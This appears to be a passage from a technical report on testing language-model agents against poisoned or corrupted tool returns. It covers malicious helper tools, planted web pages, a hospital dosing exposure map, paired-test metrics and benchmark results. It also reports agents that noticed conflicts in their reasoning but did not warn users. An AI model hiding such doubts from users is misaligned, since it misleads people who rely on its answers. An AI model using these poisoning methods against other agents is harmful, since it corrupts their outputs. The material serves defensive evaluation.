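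To measure how many tools are vulnerable, the researchers built a program called Chord, which writes a malicious helper for a given tool and runs an agent on suitable tasks. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, and tested the 66 that they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment. For 50 of the 66, the agent could be led to call the malicious helper. For 45, or 68%, the helper also managed to pollute the data. (The introduction to *Les Dissonances* presents the 68% as a share of the tools whose agents called the helper, but 45 out of 50 would be 90%.)

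The 68% is the share of tools that the attack could affect at all. Chord ran five rounds with the helper before the tool and five with it after, and one success was enough to count the tool as vulnerable. In a separate sample of ten tools, the average success rate for pollution was 17.7% when the helper ran first and 40.7% when it ran second. Even at the lower rate, a tool would have a good chance of counting as vulnerable after five independent rounds:

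1 − (1 − 0.177)⁵ ≈ 62%.

Every round also began with the malicious tool already on the agent's list, so the study measures what can happen after someone installs such a tool, not how often people install one.

More capable models were easier to fool. The agent called the helper before the legitimate tool in 25.9% of rounds with Llama-4-Scout, 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 75.2% with GPT-4o. Li, Cui and colleagues suggest that a better model is more likely to understand why the helper might be useful, while the smallest model often called tools in the wrong order. But they used GPT-4o to write the helpers, which may have made the helpers more effective against that model. None of the three is among today's strongest models, so the trend may not hold for those.

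For example, a hospital agent might use one tool to convert a patient's weight between units and another to calculate a dose from it. If the converter were corrupted, the agent would receive a correctly calculated dose for the wrong weight. A reviewer who checked only the calculator would find nothing wrong with it.

### Reports from sub-agents

A sub-agent's provider, its model or any of its tools can make its report false. An attacker who wants to mislead the main agent may need to plant only one web page that the sub-agent reads, and the main agent then sees only the sub-agent's fluent summary.

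*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) includes communication between agents in its threat model, alongside the links between agents and tools. An exposure map therefore needs to treat a sub-agent as another agent with its own list of tools. A hospital's agent that has no web search is still exposed to the open web if it calls a literature sub-agent that has one.

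### Cases outside the laboratory

Researchers and journalists have shown that planted pages can reach users of ordinary chatbots. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake, including thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up.

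In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, but others had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light, so a patient could receive the false diagnosis without having heard of the disease.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to illustrate how training data shapes what chatbots say, but the dates suggest web search played a larger part. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April 2024. The chatbots' April answers must have drawn on a preprint only days old or on the slightly older blog posts, and developers usually take much longer than that to train and release a model.

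Straight Arrow News reports that at least one other researcher cited the fake work in a research paper on dark circles around the eyes, and that this paper and the preprints have since been retracted. Before the retractions, a tool that searched only research papers could have returned the invented disease from a source that looked genuine. Chatbots later gave more skeptical answers, though not consistently. Perplexity's answers still described bixonimania as an emerging disease when ChatGPT's described it as probably made up.

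In a simpler demonstration, BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took 20 minutes to write and that within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that the topic was easy to dominate because hardly anyone searches for it.

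Companies have a commercial reason to do something similar. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a study of questions about which product in a category is best. ChatGPT cited a page on which a company had ranked itself first in about 44% of cases. Such pages are biased, but their claims may be true.

The clearest hostile case is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that publish Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, says the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the network has published about 3.6 million articles on 150 domains. In NewsGuard's test, leading chatbots repeated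 the network's false claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

NewsGuard asked about claims that the network had spread, so the 33.5% doesn't apply to ordinary news questions. The same claims may appear on other sites, and the figure doesn't show which pages the chatbots relied on. The 33.5% also combines delivery and adoption, as the PoisonedRAG success rate does.

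All of these cases involve the source behind web search, and the two demonstrations used subjects with almost no competing pages. A newly approved drug may have only a few accurate pages about it, while a common painkiller has thousands. A medication agent's web search is therefore easiest to corrupt for new and rare drugs, which are also the drugs its model has the least information about.

### Mapping a hospital medication agent

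Suppose the pharmacist's agent has four tools. Its web search covers the open internet. The hospital licenses the guideline database from a publisher and lets its senior pharmacists add local notes. A developer downloaded the dose calculator from a public repository, and the record lookup reads the hospital's own patient records. The hospital has no attack statistics, so the ratings below are judgements based on who has access to each tool.

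| Tool | Who could make it return false content | Ease of attack | Likely faults | Harm from a false return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Anyone who can publish a page that ranks well | High, especially for new or rare drugs | Outdated or mistaken pages | Moderate if the guideline database covers the drug, severe if it doesn't |
| Dose calculator | Its developer, an intruder in the developer's account, or another tool that prepares its inputs | Medium | Wrong coefficients or units | Severe, for every patient whose dose depends on the formula |
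| Guideline database | The publisher's editors, senior pharmacists, or an intruder with editing rights | Low | Typing and conversion errors, old editions | Severe, for every patient who needs the affected drug |
| Record lookup | Clinical staff, connected laboratory systems, or an intruder in the records system | Very low for outsiders | Old weights, missing allergies, wrong units | Severe, but usually for one patient at a time |

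Web search is the easiest tool to corrupt, followed by the calculator, the guideline database and the record lookup. A corrupted calculator would do the most harm, because one wrong formula can affect many drugs and few pharmacists would repeat the calculation by hand. The guideline database would do the next most harm, followed by the record lookup. Web search would do the least, as long as the agent can compare its results with the database.

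The calculator is easier to corrupt than the database and does more harm when corrupted, and the database ranks above the record lookup on both counts. The tester should therefore start with the calculator, then move to the database and the record lookup. Where web search belongs in this order depends on how often the agent relies on it alone, which the hospital can estimate from its logs. If many questions concern drugs that the database doesn't cover, web search should come first.

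Small changes to the system can change the order. If the hospital wrote its own calculator and restricted who could edit it, the calculator would be much harder to attack, although a wrong coefficient would do just as much harm. If all staff could upload documents to the guideline database, the database would move into the group that Zhan and colleagues consider most exposed.

The order also differs for ordinary faults. Staff type into patient records all day, so the record lookup is probably the most frequent source of false values, even though outsiders can hardly reach it. Its errors can spread, because the calculator uses the patient's weight from the record and the agent needs the calculator's result to choose a dose from the guideline.

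Take the Cockcroft–Gault formula, a common estimate of kidney function. For a man, it gives the rate at which the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, in millilitres per minute:

(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL).

For an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL, the calculator returns 33. If a nurse entered his weight in pounds, the record would show 132 and the calculator would return 73. Suppose the guideline recommends 5 mg twice a day for results below 50 and 10 mg for results above 50. The agent would then recommend double the correct dose, even though the calculator and the guideline database both worked properly.

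The map should therefore include an arrow from the record lookup to the calculator, and another from the calculator to the choice of dose. To test this path, the tester should change the weight in the record and check the final recommendation. Corrupting the calculator's result directly would skip the step where the agent could notice that 132 kg doesn't fit the rest of the patient's record.

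## Designing a test with corrupted tool returns

After choosing a tool from the exposure map, the tester measures what the agent does when that tool returns something false. Agents also make mistakes when their tools work correctly, so the corruption may not have caused a wrong answer. To separate its effect from the agent's ordinary mistakes, a paired test runs the same agent on the same tasks with clean returns and again with corrupted ones.

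Most of the method comes from two studies. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a paired test for agents that answer questions about data tables. Yang and colleagues tested agents with web search, a sub-agent that summarised documents, and a tool that ran code.

### Running the same tasks twice

The tester starts by choosing the tasks and setting their correct answers. Someone else should check those answers independently, because errors in the questions or answers count against an agent that was right. When Tao and Yin recalculated the answers to 60 numerical tasks, they found seven wrong values, two ties they had missed and two questions with no single correct answer. Both of those questions ranked marketing channels by conversion rate without saying whether to divide by clicks or by views.

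Each task also needs a false answer, chosen in advance and clearly different from the true one. Yang and colleagues wanted several distinct false answers to every search question, so they dropped 14 questions with only two possible answers and kept 418. They gave every model the same false answers. Many of the true answers change over time, so they fixed the date at 21 April 2026 for those answers, the agent's instructions and the search tool.

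The next step is a clean run, in which the agent uses the tool normally. Yang and colleagues also ran every question three times without a tool to find out what each model already knew. They counted an answer as known if the model got it right at least twice, since a single correct answer might have been a lucky guess.

Live tools can return different results from one day to the next, and the tester could mistake such a change for an effect of the corruption. Zhan and colleagues avoided this by having POTEMKIN serve saved copies of the results.

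For the corrupted run, the tester changes only the part of the return that bears on the answer. ToxicBench does this with a proxy that, like POTEMKIN, sits between the tool and the agent. The proxy saves the true result and passes on an edited copy. In one task, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The true result is Store B with $450,000, but the edited copy shows Store A with the same amount. The amount is reasonable, so the agent can discover the error only by checking the rows of the table.

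Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the search results so that the false answer fitted the surrounding text. They accepted an altered return only if it contained the false answer and no detectable trace of the true one. An experiment by Tao and Yin shows why the second condition matters. Their tool gave the same value in three places, once as a number and twice as text. The agent still answered 20 of 24 questions correctly when they altered only the number, but none when they altered all three. In the pharmacist's case, a tester who changed "5 mg twice a day" to "50 mg twice a day" but left "10 mg daily in total" further down could make the agent look far more resistant than it is.

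Changes in layout or writing style can also reveal the corruption. A model might recognise its own writing, so Zhan and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to write their false content, since none of the agents in their test ran on Gemini.

The tester then runs the agent again with the same model, instructions, tools and step limit, and scores both runs by the same rules. The corruption must reach the agent before it writes its answer. Tao and Yin left out their results for PandasAI, a data-analysis framework, because their software had altered the final response after the agent finished, so the agent had no chance to notice the change.

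### Leaving the source unchanged

ToxicBench leaves the tables behind the tool unchanged, so a careful agent can still find the true answer. If Tao and Yin had altered the tables, an agent that read them faithfully would have reported the false figure and had nowhere to find the true one.

They confirmed this by running scripts without any language model. In 119 of the 131 tasks they kept, the altered return clearly changed the conclusion. In all 119, a second look at the raw data recovered the true answer, provided that the proxy corrupted only the first return. (In most of the other 12 tasks, the return in this check did not contain the value that the proxy was supposed to change.)

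A hospital has a more pressing reason not to alter the source, because a false dose in the live guideline database could reach a clinician outside the test.

The tester also has to decide how long the corruption lasts. If the proxy alters only the first return, an agent can recover by calling the tool again, whether or not it suspected anything. If the proxy alters every matching return, the agent has to find the answer another way. A thorough test includes both versions, because the first resembles a temporary glitch and the second resembles an altered database record.

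Even in the first version, an agent that double-checks a result in ToxicBench always queries the same tables again. The benchmark can therefore measure whether agents check their tools, but not how much an independent source would help them.

### Choosing false values

The false values should range from believable to absurd. For search, Yang and colleagues used three levels. For a question about who is chancellor of Germany, the most plausible false answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The second was "11", the correct answer to a different question, and the third was Teslan Fengrave, a name they invented.

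For the code tool, the plausible errors multiplied or divided each result by a factor of up to 2, and the large errors did so by a factor of about 2 to 101. The sign was also reversed in half of the problems. The error levels are not comparable across tools. In the sub-agent test, the first level replaced a true claim in the summary with a false one, while the second added a false claim and kept the true ones.

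The result of a test with only one level of plausibility depends heavily on which level the tester chooses. In web search, the average adoption rate was 68.0% for plausible falsehoods but 12.6% for unrelated ones. For the pharmacist's drug, whose correct dose is 5 mg, a tester could use 10 mg (the dose for patients with better kidney function), 50 mg and 5,000 mg. An agent that rejects only the 5,000 mg dose is not safe to use.

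The kind of error should vary as well. Some corruptions in ToxicBench change quantities, for instance by scaling a total. Others leave every number intact but change its meaning, such as by swapping the labels of the treatment and control groups in a trial. An agent that checks whether numbers fall within a normal range could catch some errors of the first kind, but that check would miss all of the second.

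### Seven measures and a worked example

Suppose a hospital puts 200 drug questions to the pharmacist's agent (all numbers here are invented). With clean tool returns, the agent answers 184 correctly. With corruption switched on, the false content reaches the agent in 180 runs, and 108 of its answers repeat it. Six of those 108 include a warning.

Without the tool, the model correctly answers 100 of the 180 questions, but it repeats the falsehood on 45 of those 100 when the tool returns it. In the 72 runs where the agent receives the falsehood but doesn't repeat it, it answers correctly 42 times, makes some other mistake 12 times and declines to answer 18 times. It also correctly answers 18 of the 20 questions where the falsehood isn't delivered. The agent makes a further check in 90 of the 180 runs, but still repeats the falsehood in 36 of those 90.

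| Measure | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate | Runs in which the corrupted content reached the agent ÷ all runs with corruption switched on | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
| Adoption rate | Answers that repeat the falsehood ÷ runs with delivery | 108 ÷ 180 = 60% |
| Override rate | The adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% |
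| Warning rate | Adopting answers that warn the user ÷ all adopting answers | 6 ÷ 108 = 5.6% |
| Task success | Correct answers ÷ all runs | Clean: 184 ÷ 200 = 92%. Corrupted: 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |
| Adoption after checking | Runs in which the agent checks and still repeats the falsehood ÷ runs with delivery | 36 ÷ 180 = 20% |
| Drift rate | Wrong answers ÷ runs with delivery in which the agent gives an answer | 120 ÷ 162 = 74% |

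The delivery and adoption rates multiply to 54%, the share of all runs that end in the falsehood. A delivery rate of 60% and an adoption rate of 90% would also give 54%, but that agent would be much more gullible and would meet the falsehood less often. In a test of four stronger models, Yang and colleagues found delivery rates from 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 100% for Grok 4.6. Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher adoption rate than Grok 4.6 (59.3% against 48.9%) but repeated the falsehood in a smaller share of all runs (about 36% against 49%).

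The override rate measures how often the model abandons a correct answer it already had for the tool's false one. On the 80 questions the model does not know, it adopts the falsehood 63 times, or 79%. An instruction to compare returns with stored knowledge could help mainly with the 45 known answers, while catching the other 63 falsehoods requires a second source. Override rates are harder to compare between models because each model knows a different set of questions.

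The warning rate shows how often users have a sign that something is wrong. Of the 108 pharmacists who receive a false dose, 102 have none. The tester has to decide in advance what counts as adoption. Yang and colleagues separately labeled answers that presented both the true and the false value without choosing between them, and did not count these as adoption.

Task success covers every run and every kind of failure, so it comes closest to what the hospital will experience. The fall from 92% to 30% is the full effect of the corruption. In ToxicBench the fall was 26 to 39 percentage points for a GPT model on 118 tasks, depending on the agent framework. But task success doesn't show why a run failed. In the example, 108 adopted falsehoods, 14 unrelated mistakes and 18 refusals all count equally as failures, although a refusal might well send the pharmacist to a better source.

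Adoption after checking covers agents that check the corrupted return and still adopt the falsehood. Tao and Yin count a check only if the agent takes a new action after the corrupted return and gets evidence relevant to the answer, for example by recalculating a total from the rows. Writing that the result has been verified doesn't count. They call it "blind compliance" when an agent adopts the falsehood without checking or pointing out a problem.

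The 20% is a share of all runs with delivery. In the runs where the agent checks, it repeats the falsehood 40% of the time (36 of 90), compared with 80% (72 of 90) in the runs where it doesn't. The difference doesn't prove that checking halves the rate, because an agent may check more often when it already has doubts. A check can also return the same falsehood. When Tao and Yin corrupted returns repeatedly, they found 101 cases of adoption after checking, and in 78 of them every relevant check was corrupted too. The tester therefore needs to record what each check returned.

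The drift rate is the measure that Zhan and colleagues used in their fact-checking tests:

DR = P(*r* ≠ *y* | *r* ≠ ⊥),

where *r* is the agent's answer, *y* is the true answer and ⊥ means that the agent declined to answer. It shows how often a user who does get an answer gets a wrong one. Excluding abstentions avoids penalising an agent for admitting uncertainty, but it also means that an agent could answer only the easiest questions and achieve a low drift rate. The hospital should report the share of abstentions next to it, which is 10% in the example (18 of 180). The drift rate also includes mistakes unrelated to the corruption, so it needs a clean run for comparison.

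### When the corruption never arrives

An agent that never calls the tool can't repeat its false statements, so a low adoption rate doesn't by itself show that the agent resists them. Zhan and colleagues found a similar problem when they planted a trap of fake papers that cited one another in a loop and recorded how often agents entered it. Llama-3 entered the trap in only 5.6% of its runs, far less often than the other agents. But it both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such an agent as untested. They measured entry into the trap rather than belief in a false statement, but the same reasoning applies to adoption.

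Restricting the results to runs where the model received the false answer solves this problem but can distort comparisons, because the set of questions can change. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini an extra instruction to compare search results with what it already knew, and its adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%. However, with the instruction, the model received false answers on 85 questions where it had not received them before, and it seldom adopted those answers. On the 316 questions where it received the false answer both with and without the instruction, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. Most of the apparent improvement came from the change in the mix of questions. A comparison between two versions of an agent should therefore include the same questions for both.

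The software that inserts the falsehood can also fail. Tao and Yin examined 3,319 recorded corruptions and flagged 204 as faulty. An operation meant to reverse the sign of the answer had often changed the first number in the return instead. Some changes had no effect, such as turning 0 into −0.0. If a tester counts these as deliveries, an agent gets credit for resisting a falsehood it never saw. Testers can find such faults if they save both the original and the altered return.

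### Checking the automatic judge

A test with thousands of answers needs automatic scoring. Yang and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to judge whether each search answer adopted the falsehood, and had three people label 200 answers without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with the majority on 197 answers (98.5%), but all three errors were missed adoptions. It found 28 of the 31 adoptions in the sample, or about 90%.

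If the hospital's judge missed adoptions at the same rate, the 108 it counted would imply about 120 real adoptions, and the adoption rate would be 66% instead of 60%. This correction is rough because it depends on just 31 cases, but it shows why the hospital should check how many adoptions the judge misses as well as its overall agreement with people.

Summaries were harder to judge than short answers. Yang and colleagues had three annotators label 155 summaries, and on 29 of them all three gave different labels. They excluded those 29 and found that the judge agreed with the majority label on 119 of the remaining 126. The true rate of agreement on ordinary summaries is presumably lower, because the excluded summaries were the most ambiguous.

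Tao and Yin used a rule-based scorer. An early version missed 64 of 193 correct answers, enough to make a good agent look poor. They repaired it, made no further changes, and tested it on 200 new runs, where it agreed with two human annotators on 192. In the other eight, it marked a correct answer as wrong.

Six of the eight errors affected the version of the agent that reviewed its own first answer. On 20 tasks with corrupted returns, the scorer gave this version a success rate of 80%, while the annotators gave it 100%. A scorer can be right 96% of the time and still rank two designs in the wrong order, perhaps because one phrases its answers unusually. The sample for human checking should therefore include answers from every version being compared.

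### How much a small sample can show

If an agent adopts no falsehoods in 100 independent runs, its true adoption rate *p* could still be nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The probability of seeing no adoptions is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 3%. At that rate, a hospital whose agent received 1,000 corrupted returns could see about 30 false answers.

If a behavior is not detected in any run, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its rate. Tao and Yin detected no blind compliance in groups of roughly 60 and 40 runs, and they report upper limits of about 5% and 7%.

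Rates in the middle of the range are uncertain too. For the hospital's override rate of 45%, based on 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 55%. If a new version of the agent had a rate of 40% on another 100 questions, the hospital would have little evidence of an improvement.

New questions add more information than repeated runs of the same ones, because a model that adopts a false dose once will often do so again. Running 180 questions once therefore gives more information than running 60 questions three times. Yang and colleagues accounted for this by resampling each question together with all its runs when they calculated confidence intervals. Similar questions also add less information than unrelated ones. This affects one of Tao and Yin's comparisons, whose 118 tasks came from 87 templates and 30 tables.

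### Tools that misbehave only sometimes

A paired test measures how an agent responds to falsehoods the tester inserts. It provides little evidence about whether a real tool is reliable, and a few trial calls may not be enough to find out. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built the 1,970-episode benchmark in *Trust No Tool* around tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and turn harmful only if the agent's final action meets a hidden condition. The harm in these episodes is an unsafe action, but a tool could return false content just as selectively.

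Ordinary faults can be selective too. A dose calculator might work for adults but fail for newborns. If one question in 1,000 concerned a newborn, a random sample of 200 questions would have about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing no newborn questions. The tester can improve the odds of catching the fault by adding unusual ages, weights, units and drugs. This works for faults that someone can anticipate, but much less well when an attacker has chosen and concealed the condition that triggers the fault.

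To expose defences that block everything, Yan and colleagues paired the harmful episodes with safe ones that had the same task and outward interface. Their score starts at 100 and subtracts twice the percentage of harmful actions that the defence accepts and 1.5 times the percentage of safe actions that it rejects, with a minimum of zero. A defence that accepts everything or rejects everything therefore scores zero. The weights reflect a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, and a hospital might reasonably choose others.

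They also trained a detector that considers both the tool's behaviour during the trial calls and the final action. It scored 84.2 on episodes similar to its training data and 56.9 on less familiar ones. Since even a detector built for tools of this kind did much worse when conditions changed, a hospital that has tested its agent still needs to compare samples of real tool returns with an independent source once the agent is in use.

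## Results on factual questions, calculation and data analysis

Most measurements outside medicine come from two studies. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models, mostly small or medium-sized, and Tao and Yin tested models from three families. In both studies, agents did well with clean tools and much worse with corrupted ones. Yang and colleagues' agents also often gave up answers that the models had got right without a tool.

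### Adoption by tool and type of falsehood

The rates below are averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or impossible value | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Correct answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
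| Sub-agent | False claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code tool | Result wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code tool | Result wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Agents accepted invented answers about three times as often as real but unrelated ones. An invented name at least looks like an answer to a question about who holds an office, and a model can't easily rule out that someone it has never heard of took over recently. The number 11 is the wrong kind of answer altogether. (The invented group also included impossible numbers and dates, such as the year 54543, so the rate for names alone may differ.)

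For search, stored knowledge partly protected the agents. The models knew roughly 55% of the answers and adopted 56.4% of the plausible falsehoods on those questions, so they must have adopted roughly 80% on the rest. For calculations, the adoption and override rates were almost the same. OpenAI's four models solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own, yet adopted the false result on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

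The 35.5% average for calculations includes false results that also had the wrong sign, which made up half of the total. Agents adopted 14.7% of those and 56.3% of the false results with the right sign. The higher figure is more relevant to the pharmacist, because a wrong coefficient in a dose calculator would rarely make a dose negative. Adoption also depended on the kind of problem. When Yang and colleagues gave seven models word problems instead of bare expressions, and kept the correct sign in every false result, average adoption was only 21.5%, ranging from 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

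Agents were also more likely to adopt a false result when the calculation was hard to do mentally. They adopted 13.0% of false sums, 42.7% of false products and 57.1% of false logarithms. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 98.7% of the false logarithms on problems it had solved without the tool.

### Model size, reasoning and stronger models

None of the 14 models resisted corruption from all three tools. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, adopted only 4.9% of the slightly wrong calculations but 67.7% of the plausible falsehoods in search results. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41.1% of the search falsehoods, the lowest rate of any model tested, as well as 8.3% of the slightly wrong calculations and 36.4% of the sub-agent's false claims. Testing an agent with a faulty calculator is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a false web page.

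Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, though the benefit varied by tool. Google's open Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters adopted 22.5% of the sub-agent's false claims, while the 12-billion-parameter version adopted 61.4%. The two adopted false calculations at nearly the same rate, 20.4% and 21.0% respectively. The larger of OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models adopted slightly more false calculations than the smaller one.

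An earlier study, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), suggests why size may help with some errors and not others. It inserted a mistake into an agent's previous tool call and measured whether the agent still completed its task. When the mistake was a missing input, the completion rate fell by 5.3 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and by only 0.2 for the one with 72 billion. When the input was present but wrong, the rate fell by 13.6 points for the smaller model and 13.0 for the larger. An agent can see that an input is missing, but to notice a wrong value it has to work out what the value should have been.

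Reasoning before answering helped more consistently. Alibaba's Qwen3 models come in versions that write out their reasoning and versions that don't, so the two can be compared fairly directly. With reasoning, adoption of plausible falsehoods from search results fell from 75.7% to 57.7% for the larger model and from 81.9% to 63.1% for the smaller one. Adoption of slightly wrong calculations fell from 37.9% to 19.2% for the larger model and from 52.2% to 39.4% for the smaller one. The smaller model adopted large calculation errors a little more often with reasoning, though this may be due to chance. The comparison covers only one model family.

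Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models.

| Model | Adoption rate | 95% interval | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 41.1–62.7% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 46.4–71.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 37.7–61.5% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 38.9–58.9% | 34.9% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the four models, but all their lower ends are above 37%. The override rates are less certain than those in the main test, because each model answered only once without the tool and a lucky guess counted as knowledge. Gemini 3.7 Flash had lower rates on the full set of questions than any of these models on the subset, so overall capability does not reliably predict resistance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

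### Facts that change and facts that don't

A model has a good reason to trust a search result over its own memory when the fact may have changed since its training. The search questions came with labels for how quickly their answers change, and adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 66.1% for slow-changing facts and 76.6% for fast-changing ones.

The override rates hardly varied, at 53.9%, 53.6% and 56.1%. If agents gave up correct answers mainly because those answers might have been out of date, they should have kept many more of the answers that can't go out of date. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading corrupted search results, several named Albert II, a monkey whose flight never reached orbit.

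The sub-agent results show a clearer effect of familiarity. Agents adopted 24.0% of the false claims about well-known older papers and 55.4% of those about papers published after the models' training. The override rates were 18.8% for the older papers and 49.4% for the newer ones. New treatment guidelines are like the newer papers.

### Longer tasks and combinations of tools

Agents showed little sign of being more careful in the longer, harder tests, so there is little evidence that simple questions exaggerate the problem. On questions that required two to four linked facts, three models adopted 58.9% of the falsehoods from search and had an override rate of 47.3%.

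In another test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts that only the sub-agent could read. The sub-agent returned a report of eight to ten sentences, with one decisive sentence changed to support a wrong option. The models chose that option 94.7% of the time. The override rate was 91.9%, but this probably overstates how much the models knew. Without a report, they averaged 40.3% on these four-option questions. A model counted as knowing an answer if it was right in at least two of three attempts, which random guessing would achieve on about 16% of questions.

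The two-tool tasks are closer to the pharmacist's case, in which one tool supplies a number that another uses. Six models had to find a literary fact, match it to a value in a table and do a calculation with that value. They got 98.4% of the tasks right when the search results and calculations were clean, and 19.8% when both tools were corrupted. In a version where a sub-agent supplied the fact instead of web search, corruption lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 26.2%.

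Agents seem to have had little more chance of catching two falsehoods than one. With search and code, they adopted 62.6% of the false facts and 52.7% of the false calculations. If these were independent risks, the chance of avoiding both would be

(1 − 0.626) × (1 − 0.527) ≈ 18%,

which is close to the observed accuracy. The estimate is rough, because it uses averages over six models and some runs received only one of the two falsehoods.

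### Data analysis in ToxicBench

In ToxicBench, an agent could usually correct an error by looking at the table again. The GPT model's task success still fell in all three agent frameworks that Tao and Yin used, from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen.

These figures include runs in which the corruption never reached the agent. It reached the agent in 86% of runs in LangGraph and AutoGen and 74% in smolagents. If the other runs were unaffected, the average loss when it did was about 37 points in LangGraph, 30 in AutoGen and 53 in smolagents.

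The table compares models on a smaller set of tasks, with 34 numerical tasks and 24 about labels, column meanings and supporting evidence. It gives averages over the same three frameworks.

| Model | Numerical tasks: clean → corrupted | Labels, meanings and evidence: clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% → 49% | 100% → 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% → 78% | 94% → 85% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% → 53% | 100% → 67% |

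Claude's performance fell the least on both sets. On the larger set of 118 tasks in LangGraph, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89% of corrupted runs, compared with 67% for the GPT model. Which framework did better depended on the type of task. With corrupted returns, GPT-5.4-mini solved 32% of the numerical tasks in LangGraph and 62% in smolagents, but 79% of the other tasks in LangGraph and 46% in smolagents. A hospital would therefore need to test the model and the framework together.

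Success also varied with the kind of error. The next table averages over nine combinations of model and framework.

| Error in the return | Task success | Runs with a check after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Total or average scaled up or down | 50% | 21% |
| Items swapped in a ranking | 58% | 17% |
| Labels swapped | 59% | 21% |
| Treatment and control groups swapped | 59% | 18% |
| Outdated description of the data | 65% | 67% |
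| Misleading selection of evidence | 69% | 44% |
| Column meanings swapped | 96% | 46% |

The four errors that agents checked least often did the most damage. Agents may stop when they see a total or the name of a winning store because it looks like a finished answer. An agent that has read a description of a column still has to open the table, where it can find the correct data. However, each kind of error was tested on different tasks, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

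The tables had at most 12 rows, and a typical numerical table had five or six. An agent can read a whole table of that size in one call. In a hospital database with millions of records, it would have to write a second query to check the first, and might repeat the same mistake.

### Noticing a problem without telling the user

Agents often showed signs of noticing that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues found that agents tended to make more tool calls when tools returned corrupted results, especially with the code tool. The two Qwen3 reasoning models, whose full reasoning was available, mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a slightly wrong calculation. Their reasoning contained the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs.

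The models told the user almost none of this. None of the smaller Qwen3 model's 355 false answers in those runs included a warning, and only 12 of the larger model's 173 did. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false information in the search and code tests included a warning. Muse Glimmer accounted for most of these warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

The figures for noticing are less solid than those for warning. OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a readable summary for just 43 of its 519 adopting search runs. The model mentioned a conflict in 27 of those 43 runs and warned the user in none. In the code tests, remarks about rounding or formatting could also count as conflicts. Human reviewers of the Qwen3 models' search runs disagreed with about one in six of the conflicts that the automatic judge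 had found. The analysis also covers only runs that ended in a false answer. It excludes runs in which the agent noticed a problem and then answered correctly, so it can't show how often noticing helps.

The search instructions may have discouraged warnings by asking the agent to end with a short final answer. But they left room for an explanation before it, and Muse Glimmer, given the same instructions, warned the user in 53.3% of the search answers in which it adopted false information. It gave no warning in any of its 37 readable false answers to calculations in the code tests.

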